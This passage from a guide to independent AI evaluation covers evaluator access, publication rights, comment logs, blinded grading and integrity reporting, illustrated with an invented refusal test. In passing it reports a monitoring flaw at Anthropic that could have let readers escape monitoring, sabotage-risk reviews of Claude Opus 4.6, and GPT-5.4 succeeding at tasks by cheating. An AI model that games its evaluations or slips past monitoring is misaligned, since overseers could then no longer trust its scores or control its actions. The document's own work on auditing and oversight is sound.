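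The simplest standard for access is parity with the developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This avoids having to list every useful system in advance, and makes it harder for the developer to claim that sharing something its own staff use every day is impractical. The contract should name the team whose access evaluators will match, because otherwise the developer can later pick one with little access. In the invented refusal test, evaluators should have the same access as the people who run the developer's own refusal tests, who can presumably read the system prompt and turn off the safety filters.

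Developers will still refuse some requests, and some refusals will be reasonable. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. Kalkar and colleagues would also record why the evaluator wanted the information, when they asked for it and how its absence affects the assessment. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an impartial arbitrator, which AI evaluation does not yet have, would settle any remaining dispute.

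Their other suggestion, which needs no new institution, is to treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Suppose the developer won't reveal the filter settings for the refusal test. The evaluator can report that 478 of 500 requests were refused, but not whether the model refused them or a filter that the developer could switch off did. If the question was whether the model itself is safe to sell, the evidence doesn't settle it. The developer then gains much less from withholding the settings.

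Selective information is harder to handle than an open refusal, because the evaluator may not know that anything is missing. It can also happen without any intent to mislead. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company to extract data from its automated system. When the state's auditors asked the agency for data, it failed to provide anything credible, complete and timely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that investigators at OpenAI noticed gaps in the transcripts they had received, and got a more complete set only on their third and last visit.

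An evaluator can check for missing records by first asking how many there are. If the monitoring system logged 12,400 alerts in a month and the developer hands over 9,000, the evaluator knows to ask about the other 3,400. Getting an index of all 12,400 and picking the sample at random is better still. Charnock and colleagues recommend checking documents against what staff say and what the live systems do, since comparing sources may reveal what one of them leaves out.

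Staff may be reluctant to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A contract can help by listing the subjects staff may discuss freely, and the developer should send that list to staff.

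### Too little time

The OpenAI investigation was supposed to take two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in early drafts of their report. Without those visits, they would have had to write the report from the incomplete transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to the extra visits, but it could have refused them.

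Developers prefer fixed access periods because they can plan for supervision and staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept this advantage but warn that a hard deadline discourages evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. Alternatively, access can continue until the evaluator has met agreed conditions, such as completing a set of tests, with a maximum length to limit the developer's commitment.

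The time an evaluation needs is easy to underestimate, because the automated part is so quick. A computer could send the 500 requests in the refusal test within an hour or two. If two people then each spend three minutes grading every reply, the grading takes

500 × 2 × 3 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

An evaluator who has four days and one grader will drop the second reading, and may have to skim the first. The contract should therefore base the minimum period on a list of tasks, including repeats and drafting. The period should begin when the evaluator's accounts work, since an evaluator can easily lose the first week to missing passwords. If time still runs out, the report should state which tasks the evaluator dropped.

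The developer can also choose when an assessment takes place. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may be more willing to commission one-off assessments when they expect good results, and that a predictable schedule gives them time to put things in order beforehand. Surprise visits would reduce this problem, but they are expensive to arrange when visitors need vetting and special laptops. Charnock and colleagues favour keeping evaluators at the company continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its views, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

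### Secrecy and the right to publish

Most evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything private. Reuters saw one AI company's contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the definition covers everything non-public that the evaluator learns, it includes the findings, because an unreleased model's performance isn't public until the evaluator reports it.

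METR's engagements show how much these terms vary. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Charnock and colleagues say that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied private information for METR's later *Frontier Risk Report* and let METR publish without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't see where the gaps are.

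The terms of the Hugging Face investigation allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. OpenAI could therefore have removed all of the report's findings, but it seems to have redacted sparingly. According to a statement at the top of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where marked.

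Reuters reports that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had partly shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Readers know about this subtler influence only because the investigators disclosed it. A narrower redaction clause wouldn't have removed the concern, because the investigators could have it without any demand from OpenAI.

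### What the embedded evaluators were promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

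Anthropic's arrangement has since begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports the company's 15 October announcement that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

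METR's embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to have uninvolved colleagues check the team's conclusions.

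Other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but don't have an employee's access. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. This is partly reasonable, since newcomers make more mistakes, but it also gives them a reason to please Anthropic, which decides when they have earned more freedom. A reader who sees that Anthropic "worked with independent evaluators" should find out which tier they were in.

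These accounts all draw on Anthropic's own description. The terms will matter most when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic badly wants to keep private. OpenAI was further behind; in October it said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

### The developers' case for reviewing a draft

Developers give three main reasons for wanting to see a report before the public does, and all of them have some force.

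Security can justify delaying the publication of a finding, but rarely deleting it permanently. If METR had published the labelling flaw at Anthropic before the company could fix it, the report would have shown readers how to escape the monitoring. That danger mostly passes once the developer fixes the flaw, so the contract can set a date for publishing the details. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the company's board or a similar body, so that a developer can't use the delay to avoid acting.

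Trade secrets are more difficult, because readers may need the secret information to judge the risk. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, based on interviews with staff and on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*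 (2026). He also said that this work was separate from the embedded arrangement.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable, and METR did publish its main conclusion. But readers have to take the detailed estimates on trust, and the person who decided what to remove works for the company with the most to lose. To help address this, someone independent could compare the full and redacted versions. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports. It found the redactions in a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by AI models justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. When the redacted report is METR's own, someone else has to make the comparison. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to an oversight body as well as the company, and to a regulator or court if the company needs to take corrective action.

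Developers also worry that an evaluator who learns their secrets will take them to a rival. Company laptops, limits on copying and a waiting period before the evaluator can join a competitor reduce this risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less of a threat than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

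The last reason is that evaluators make mistakes. A developer may know, for example, that its server was failing on the afternoon when 11 replies came back blank. Evaluators should want to hear this before they publish. This is a strong reason to let the developer comment on the draft, but not to let it approve the text, since it can point out an error without the power to block the report.

Some developers would like an exit clause that lets them block an assessment's findings as long as the public still learns its purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues think this might persuade more companies to take part, but they recognise that it would let a developer hide bad results. Suppose ten developers are assessed, four of the assessments find serious problems, and all four of those developers use the clause. The public sees six reassuring reports and four bare notices. The notices are useful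 because they lead readers to suspect that something went wrong, whereas without them readers would see only the six good results. But a developer with a real security concern would also leave only a notice, so readers couldn't tell which notices to worry about.

### A procedure for comments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that people who review a developer's safety reasoning have enough time and repeated rounds of feedback with the developer. Such conversations clear up misunderstandings. They are also where a firm conclusion can gradually turn into a mild one, with no single change that anyone would object to. The following procedure keeps the benefit while leaving a record:

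1. The evaluator saves a dated copy of the draft and sends it to one named person at the developer.
2. The developer has a fixed period, such as ten working days, to reply in writing. It marks each comment as a factual correction, a request to redact or a disagreement.
3. A factual correction comes with evidence, and a request to redact names the category in the contract that it falls under.
4. The evaluator decides on each comment and records the decision in a log. A colleague who hasn't dealt with the developer checks any change that affects a conclusion.
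5. The evaluator marks every redaction in the published text and states whether it affects the conclusions.
6. If the two sides still disagree, the developer writes a response, which the evaluator publishes alongside the report.
7. When the period ends, the evaluator can publish whether or not the developer has replied.

Part of the log for the refusal test, in which the model refused 478 of 500 requests, might look like this:

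| Developer's comment | Type | Decision | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested version dates from 28 May, not 18 May | Factual correction | Accepted; our own records confirm it | None |
| Remove the wording of a disguise that still works | Redaction (security) | Accepted for 90 days; marked in the text | None; the success rate stays in |
| Leave out the 40 requests about prescription fraud as untypical | Disagreement | Rejected; the test plan includes them | Would have raised the refusal rate from 95.6% to 97.2% |
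| Change "narrowly passed" to "passed" | Disagreement | Rejected; the margin is three requests | Would have hidden how close the result was |

The log should include comments on tone, such as the one in the last row, because readers remember the adjective longer than the interval. It should also include comments made by phone. The evaluator can ask the caller to email the point, or can write it down and send it to the caller for confirmation.

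Some comments lead the developer to change its own conduct or documents, which is usually good but can confuse readers about what the evaluator originally found. Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 during METR's review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that readers use the first review because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section on AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion, so the process evidently left room for serious criticism.

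An evaluator can treat a fix to a model in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company correct a problem, have the evaluator retest it and check for new faults, and keep any unresolved issue visible in the record. For the refusal test, the report would give the original result, 478 out of 500, and the score after the fix separately. The retest needs new requests because the developer has now seen some of the old ones.

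### Bias without pressure

A good contract can't protect an evaluator from a bias they don't notice. The clearest evidence of such a bias comes from a study of forensic experts. Murrie and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some of the experts to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had.

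Because the experts scored the same files, differences between the offenders can't explain the result. The experts' belief about who was paying them seems to have been enough to produce it. The effect was larger on the scoring system that required more personal judgment. It may not be the same size in AI evaluations, where graders don't work for opposing sides in court. But deciding whether a half-refusal contains "a useful part of the answer" also takes judgment, and the grader often knows which company commissioned the work. Kalkar and colleagues, who also draw on forensic science, argue that evaluators should plan for bias instead of relying on credentials or good intentions to prevent it.

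Blinded grading hides the information that could sway the grader. For the refusal test, it could work as follows:

1. Someone who won't do any grading removes the names of the model and developer from the replies and gives each reply a random code.
2. They mix in replies from two or three other models to the same requests.
3. The graders score the replies in random order. They don't know the pass mark or the running total.
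4. The graders submit their final scores before anyone matches the codes to the models.

Blinding is rarely perfect, because a grader who reads a lot of AI text may recognise a model's style. The evaluator can ask the graders afterwards to guess which replies came from the client's model. If they do much better than chance, the evaluator should disclose that in the report. When a language model does the grading, its instructions should also leave out the developer's name and the pass mark. Blinding can't remove bias from earlier decisions, such as which crimes the requests should cover.

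Double scoring means that two people grade each reply without seeing the other's score. Suppose they produce these results:

| | Grader B: refusal | Grader B: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: refusal | 465 | 15 |
| Grader A: not a refusal | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 480 of 500 replies, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But both called nearly everything a refusal, so they would have agreed on most replies even if they had handed out their scores at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

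κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Grader A called 96% of the replies refusals and grader B called 94% refusals. The chance that both would say "refusal" at random is 0.96 × 0.94, and the chance that neither would is 0.04 × 0.06. These add up to about 0.905, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.58 is fairly mediocre. The result also depends on the 20 disputed replies. Grader A counted 480 refusals (96%), which passes the 95% threshold, while grader B counted 470 (94%), which fails. An evaluator with only one grader would have reported a pass or a fail without knowing that another grader could easily have reached the opposite result.

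Grader A was more lenient in 15 of the 20 disagreements. If the two graders were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so they probably read the rubric differently. A third person, also blinded, can settle the 20 replies. The evaluator should publish the four counts along with kappa, because kappa can be low when failures are rare, even if the graders agree on almost all replies.

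High agreement between graders doesn't show that they are unbiased. Two graders who both hope the client will pass may count the same half-refusals as refusals and agree almost perfectly. To check for this, an evaluator can run a small version of the forensic experiment by giving all the graders the same replies but telling only a random half who the client is. If the informed graders count more refusals than the blinded ones, by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should use the blinded scores.

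## Writing the integrity section of the audit report

By the end of an audit, a careful evaluator has a hashed test plan, an amendment log, a list of everyone who held the questions, results from several rounds of control prompts and a record of the developer's comments. Readers benefit only from what the published report includes. The integrity section, which most published reports have lacked, explains how the evaluator protected the process and where that protection failed.

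### The part that reports leave out

The main evidence comes from *Audit Cards*. Staufer and colleagues picked 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, and scored each by hand on nine items. A report got 2 for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none. Average scores were highest for the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25). They were low for access and resources (0.35) and lowest for integrity (0.15), which here means how the evaluators were selected and paid and what conflicts of interest they had.

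Three of the 20 reports scored 1 and the other 17 scored 0, giving an average of 0.15. The three were Cohere's paper on its Aya model and two of Google's Gemini papers. Even these tended to describe the contracts of people who provided human scores for comparison, not those of the team that ran the evaluation. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored 0, although this information is most useful to readers when the evaluator claims to be independent. Some of these organisations describe their funding on their websites, but readers of a report may not think to look there.

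The scale is crude, but a finer one would hardly have changed the results, since 17 of the 20 reports had nothing to grade. The researchers chose the reports themselves, and the sample isn't representative. The study also measured what evaluators reported rather than what they did. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, could get full marks for that part of the review item. A zero for integrity therefore means only that readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had a conflict of interest.

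Evaluators had few instructions to follow. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity, but only two did so for the evaluators' access and resources. The European Union's rules were the only regulation among the eight, and their draft code of practice required a check for conflicts of interest but did not explicitly require the developer's report to describe them.

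In interviews for the study, someone who develops evaluations at an AI company attributed the omissions to evaluators' lack of time and to some evaluators' belief that the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. Other interviewees said that people in the field judge evaluators informally, by reputation and by impressions of their work. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to want more than informal judgments, because the same audit firms reported more honestly under one set of rules than under another.

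Later evidence is thin. Some recent reports disclose much more, such as METR's report on GPT-5, which disclosed that OpenAI's staff had to approve the text. But in 2026, when Adan and colleagues studied the independence of African evaluation projects and international joint tests, they had only public documents to work from and couldn't see the contracts. They warned that "not documented" meant only that nobody had reported something, not that it was absent. Readers of most evaluation reports have the same difficulty. If a report doesn't mention conflicts of interest, the evaluator may have had none, had several, or never considered the question.

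### The Audit Cards checklist

Staufer and colleagues drew up a checklist to fill the gap, based on 25 earlier papers and their own interviews. Its integrity questions cover selection, conflicts of interest and pay. For selection, evaluators explain how they were found and recruited, what the criteria were, whether there was an open call, and whether an independent third party helped choose them. For conflicts of interest, they list their relationships with the developer, any earlier payments from it and any financial interest in the evaluation, and say what they did to limit the effect. For pay, they state whether they received a fixed fee or an hourly rate, whether anything rewarded a particular result, and what their contract stopped them from disclosing.

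An evaluator can answer most of these questions in a few sentences, but can't expose opinion shopping without the developer's help. An evaluator who writes "The developer approached us in March" may be giving a complete and honest answer, unaware that the developer had already dismissed two others. The developer has to supply the information about earlier evaluators, and the evaluator should attribute it to the developer.

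Other parts of the checklist cover the version tested, the time allowed, redactions, and the changes that would make the result obsolete, which none of the 20 reports specified. But Staufer and colleagues don't ask about contamination, who had held the test material, or departures from a test plan. They ask which version the evaluator tested, but not whether it changed during the test. This is partly deliberate, because they refer evaluators to other publications for the details of each method. But an evaluator could rewrite the scoring rule halfway through a test and still complete the whole checklist truthfully.

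### Other reporting standards

Version 1 of AEF-1, the standard that bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate, dates from December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues give its full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. *AI Evaluator Forum*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists speakers for the launch, including staff from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and Transluce itself. Evaluators therefore wrote the conditions they would have to meet. They know the practical problems well but also have a reason to avoid conditions they can't afford.

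One condition of AEF-1 is that evaluators get sufficient access and resources. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, says it meets this by testing versions as close as possible to the one that will go on sale, and by also requesting versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which configurations it had for each evaluation, so readers can see whether an alarming result came from a model that customers will never use. This is more useful than a bare claim to follow AEF-1, which describes the evaluator's policy and not what happened in a particular audit. The report should list any condition the evaluator couldn't meet. Adan and colleagues found that AEF-1 fitted some of their projects imperfectly, because it was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems.

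STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in 2025, is for the reports that developers publish about their own models. It is meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge whether the tests were rigorous. It focuses first on benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and provides a three-page template with examples of good entries.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most detailed advice on recording changes. It advises evaluators to log each change to the protocol, record the settings they tried and discarded, and label every run as debugging, tuning or the final test. An auditor who later sees three complete runs can then check that the evaluator reported the one labelled as final, and not the one with the best score.

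The Network's definition of preregistration includes not only a test plan but also writing and approving a draft of the results report before the evaluator starts setting up the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers makes the evaluator decide how to word a failure before knowing whether there will be one. The guidance covers only automated tests, not red-teaming or studies with human participants.

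The post by Canada's institute for the AAIMES Network applies to all kinds of evaluations and lists five things every evaluator should disclose at a minimum: the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any potential conflicts of interest. To disclose conflicts, evaluators should describe their relationship with the developer so that readers can decide whether they need a further independent test.

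OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether a score means what it appears to mean. It asks that reports specify the claim being tested, the tasks, the system, the budget and the methods used to get the best performance from the model. It also asks evaluators to explain how they looked for contamination, cheating and similar problems, and how confirmed cases affected the score. Its example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which discounting the successes that came from cheating lowered the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

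The playbook's list omits who chose or paid the evaluator, what the contract allowed, and how the developer commented on the draft. The summary of the list in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* omits them too. OpenAI may have left these subjects out because it was writing about technical validity, but it negotiates such contracts itself and could have said a lot about them. A reader who treated the playbook as a complete standard would overlook them.

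The playbook also shows why a report should disclose help from the developer. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This may well produce a better test, since OpenAI knows its models best. But it also means OpenAI has influenced the harness, and readers should know that when they compare the score with a rival's.

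The documents complement each other fairly well:

| Field | Staufer and colleagues | The Network and Canada's institute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and ties | Detailed questions on selection, conflicts and pay | Relationship with the developer | Nothing |
| Plan and amendments | Nothing | Every change, with the reason and effect | Changes of harness between evaluations |
| Custody of test material | Nothing | Whether the dataset is public or private | A preference for private or new tasks |
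| Contamination checks | Nothing | Held-out questions as a control | How evaluators checked, and the effect on the score |
| Model identity | Version, and what would make the result obsolete | Version, host, settings and safeguards | Model, settings, tools, harness and safeguards |
| Developer's comments | Who reviewed the work, and what changed as a result | Nothing | Nothing |
| Redactions | What the public version leaves out | What evaluators may withhold, and from whom | An exception for security and confidentiality |
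| Known failures | Limitations | Problems found, and what the evaluator did about them | Confirmed cases of cheating, contamination and so on |

### A combined template

An integrity section that combines these documents with the safeguards described so far would have eight fields:

1. Evaluator and ties: who chose the evaluator and from how many candidates; who paid, how much and on what terms; what share of the evaluator's income this was, counting free tokens; earlier work for the developer; shares, former jobs and job offers. The developer names any other evaluator it engaged or dismissed for the same work.
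2. Plan and amendments: when the evaluator fixed the plan, how readers can verify the date, and how many amendments followed. For any amendment made after someone had seen results, the section gives the score under the old rule and the new one.
3. Custody of test material: who had the questions and the answers, when they received them, and through which accounts and companies the questions passed.
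4. Contamination checks: which checks the evaluator ran, what each could have detected, the result with its margin of error, and which checks they couldn't run.
5. Model identity: the exact version and configuration, the evidence that it stayed the same, how it differs from the product on sale, and which changes would void the result.
6. Developer's comments: how long the developer had the draft, how many comments it made, which ones the evaluator accepted, and whether it could block publication. Help with the harness also goes here.
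7. Redactions: how many there are, who asked for them and why, and whether they affect the conclusions.
8. Known failures: every point at which a safeguard failed, how the evaluator found out, and what the failure could have done to the result.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could make the assessment less independent, or at least less believable. The sixth field should therefore also record whether the evaluator had to leave their notes on the developer's computers.

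Every field needs an entry, even if it is only "none" or "we did not check". Readers can then tell an evaluator who made no amendments from one who forgot to mention them. "We did not look for contamination, because we wrote all the questions last month and showed them to nobody" is a good entry. Evaluators can protect their staff's privacy by describing the team as a whole, for example by saying that one of its four members used to work for the developer.

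### One audit, reported in two ways

Suppose a small nonprofit tests the next version of the invented model, using 500 new requests for help with serious crimes. As before, the model has to refuse at least 95%. It refuses 481, or 96.2%. Three days after the developer closes the test accounts, the evaluator discovers that a staff member pasted 80 of the requests into an ordinary account on the developer's own service in August, while trying out the grading instructions. The service stores what people type, and the developer finished the model two weeks after the requests were pasted, so the developer could have trained the model on them.

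The evaluator could write the integrity section in either of these ways:

| Field | Vague entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and ties | An external team of experts conducted the audit. | The developer chose us from three bidders and says it engaged nobody else. It paid a fixed fee of $90,000 and gave us tokens worth $15,000, together 12% of our income this year. It also paid us for an audit in June. One of our four team members worked there until 2024. None of us owns shares in it. |
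| Plan and amendments | We followed a predefined plan, with minor adjustments. | We published a hash of the plan on 1 September, three days before we got access. There was one amendment. After seeing the score, we removed 80 requests from the headline figure, which lowered it from 96.2% to 95.5%. |
| Custody of test material | We took strict precautions to protect the test material. | Five people had the requests: our team and one outside reviewer. The developer had agreed not to store anything from our test account. On 20 August, one of us sent 80 requests through an ordinary account that this agreement doesn't cover. |
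| Contamination checks | We checked the results for signs of contamination. | The model refused all 80 exposed requests and 401 of the other 420. If exposure made no difference, all 19 failures would fall among the other 420 about 3% of the time. The developer says it didn't train on the 80. We couldn't search its training data. |
| Model identity | We tested the latest version of the model. | We tested the version dated 3 September, with the public system prompt and filters. Control prompts showed no change during the test or after the release. The result lapses if the developer changes the weights, the system prompt or the filters. |
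| Developer's comments | The developer reviewed a draft for accuracy. | The developer had ten working days and made seven comments: three corrections, two requests for redactions and two objections. We accepted the corrections, which changed no figures. We rejected an objection to using 95.5% as the headline figure. The developer couldn't block the report. |
| Redactions | We have left out some sensitive details. | We removed one passage, which gives the wording of a disguise that still works, and will publish it on 15 January. It doesn't affect the conclusions. We refused to remove the amount of our fee. |
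| Known failures | Like all evaluations, this one has limitations. | We exposed 80 of the 500 requests and noticed too late to replace them. On the other 420, the model passed by two requests. The 95% interval runs from 93.5% to 97.5%, so its true refusal rate may be below the threshold. |

The vague entries are all true, but someone who read only those would conclude that the model passed with 96.2% and that nothing unusual happened. The informative entries fit on about a page, and they change the conclusion from a fairly comfortable pass to a very narrow one.

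They also let readers dispute how the test was handled. A critic could say that the evaluator should have declared the test void, or that the developer should have reopened the accounts so that the evaluator could try 80 new requests. The developer could reply that the 3% figure is weak evidence, since a model that had never seen the 80 requests could still have refused them all. The figure is also valid only if the 80 were no easier than the rest. That is a reasonable assumption if the file was in random order and the employee copied the first 80, but not if they picked out short, simple requests to try first. In that case, the entry should note the problem.

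The developer would have preferred the higher score and the evaluator would have avoided embarrassment, so both had a reason to hide this mistake. Evaluators can make such admissions easier by agreeing in the test plan to report every failure of custody, before anyone knows whose failure it will be.

A failure that changes the headline figure also belongs in the summary. People told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports at a high level, so few will reach a table near the end. The summary of this audit could read: "The model refused 95.5% of the 420 requests we had kept from the developer, just above the 95% threshold. We excluded another 80 because we mishandled them."

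### Whether disclosure helps

Psychologists have found that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't always help the people who are told about it, although the template assumes that readers benefit from knowing about an evaluator's conflicts. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and these advisers suggested higher values. They suggested even higher values when they knew that the guesser had been told how they were paid. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

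Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they feel entitled to after giving fair warning, and also to offset the discount they expect. The same could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator with an undisclosed tie reports a refusal rate that is 1 point too high. If disclosing the tie leads them to report a rate 3 points too high, and readers subtract only 1 point, the readers' estimate will be 2 points too high instead of 1.

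The coin jar experiment probably applies more to a bare declaration of interests than to a full integrity section, because its advisers gave a single number that nobody could check, while an evaluator can publish a plan, a scoring rule and a sample of replies. It still suggests that evaluators shouldn't treat disclosure as permission to drop other safeguards, so an evaluator who has declared a large fee needs blinded grading as much as before.

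Later experiments had more mixed results. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was biased. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private or when the disclosure came from someone else. Readers of an audit report usually decide without the evaluator present, so they should feel little pressure. A regulator or customer who deals with the same evaluator every month could feel more.

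Disclosure can also affect which conflicts people accept. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. An evaluator might likewise turn down free tokens for its other research if it had to print their value in every report. This may be a better argument for disclosing ties than the hope that readers will correct for them, but it applies only to ties an evaluator can avoid.

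These findings also suggest that the evaluator should, wherever possible, pair a tie with evidence of its effect. Readers who learn that the evaluator earned 12% of its income from the developer can't tell how many percentage points this moved the score. They can see the effect of exposed requests if the report gives the score both with them (96.2%) and without them (95.5%). Similarly, if a former employee of the developer graded replies, the evaluator can report that this person counted 470 refusals and a blinded colleague counted 469, which is far more useful than reporting the first count alone.

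### The cost to small evaluators

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that evaluators often lack, and that small organisations and urgent evaluations would suffer most. In the worst case, an evaluator would spend the last days of its access writing about the test instead of finishing it. Koivula and Tlaie describe the donations that support much of this work as unpredictable and insufficient, so evaluators can't count on donors to pay for the extra hours.

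How long the section takes to write depends mainly on when the evaluator collects the information. With an amendment log, an access list and a record of the developer's comments, the evaluator can fill in most of the template by copying and counting, perhaps in a day. Without those records, they would have to search old emails to work out who received which questions, and might never find out. The evaluator in the example could date its mistake only because the account's history was still available. It makes sense to create a blank document with the eight fields on the first day of the audit, and to include the writing time in the fee.

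Low-stakes evaluations can use a shorter version. Canada's institute thinks disclosure should be proportionate to the system's potential impact and risk. An evaluator comparing three customer-service chatbots could write five sentences saying who paid, which versions they tested, whether the questions were public, what they changed after seeing results, and what went wrong. Asking for all eight fields seems modest when the result of a test determines whether a model with dangerous abilities goes on sale.

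The institutes haven't settled how strict a template should be. UK AISI lists this among the open questions in the Network's discussions because evaluations vary so much. Canada's institute expects templates to become more common but warns that rigid ones can encourage gaming. For example, an evaluator who has to state the number of amendments could combine six changes into one entry. But a template that lets evaluators skip any field they consider irrelevant would probably produce many blank integrity sections. A reasonable compromise is to fix the eight fields and let evaluators decide how to answer them.

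Nobody has yet shown that a template like this one leads readers to better decisions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that few of the many existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. Researchers could test this one fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officials or buyers to read one of the two versions of the invented audit, then asking whether they would approve the model and how sure they were. If people who read the informative version were no more cautious about the 95.5%, the extra page would be hard to justify.

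Small evaluators face another disadvantage, which a shorter template wouldn't reduce. An evaluator that admits to exposing 80 requests looks careless beside a competitor that says it took "strict precautions", even if the competitor made the same mistake or never kept an access list that would have revealed it. Readers and developers choosing their next evaluator may prefer the competitor. Whoever commissions the work can prevent this by requiring every bidder to complete the same eight fields, with examples from past audits. They should be more suspicious of an evaluator whose last ten reports list no failures than of one whose reports list several small ones.

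## Verifying what a report says about its own process

Anyone can write that they took "strict precautions", and a false claim will go unnoticed unless somebody checks it. A member of the public can make some checks using only the report and a few other published documents. An insurer can ask for more information before it agrees to cover a model, and a regulator may have the power to demand it.

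### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least:

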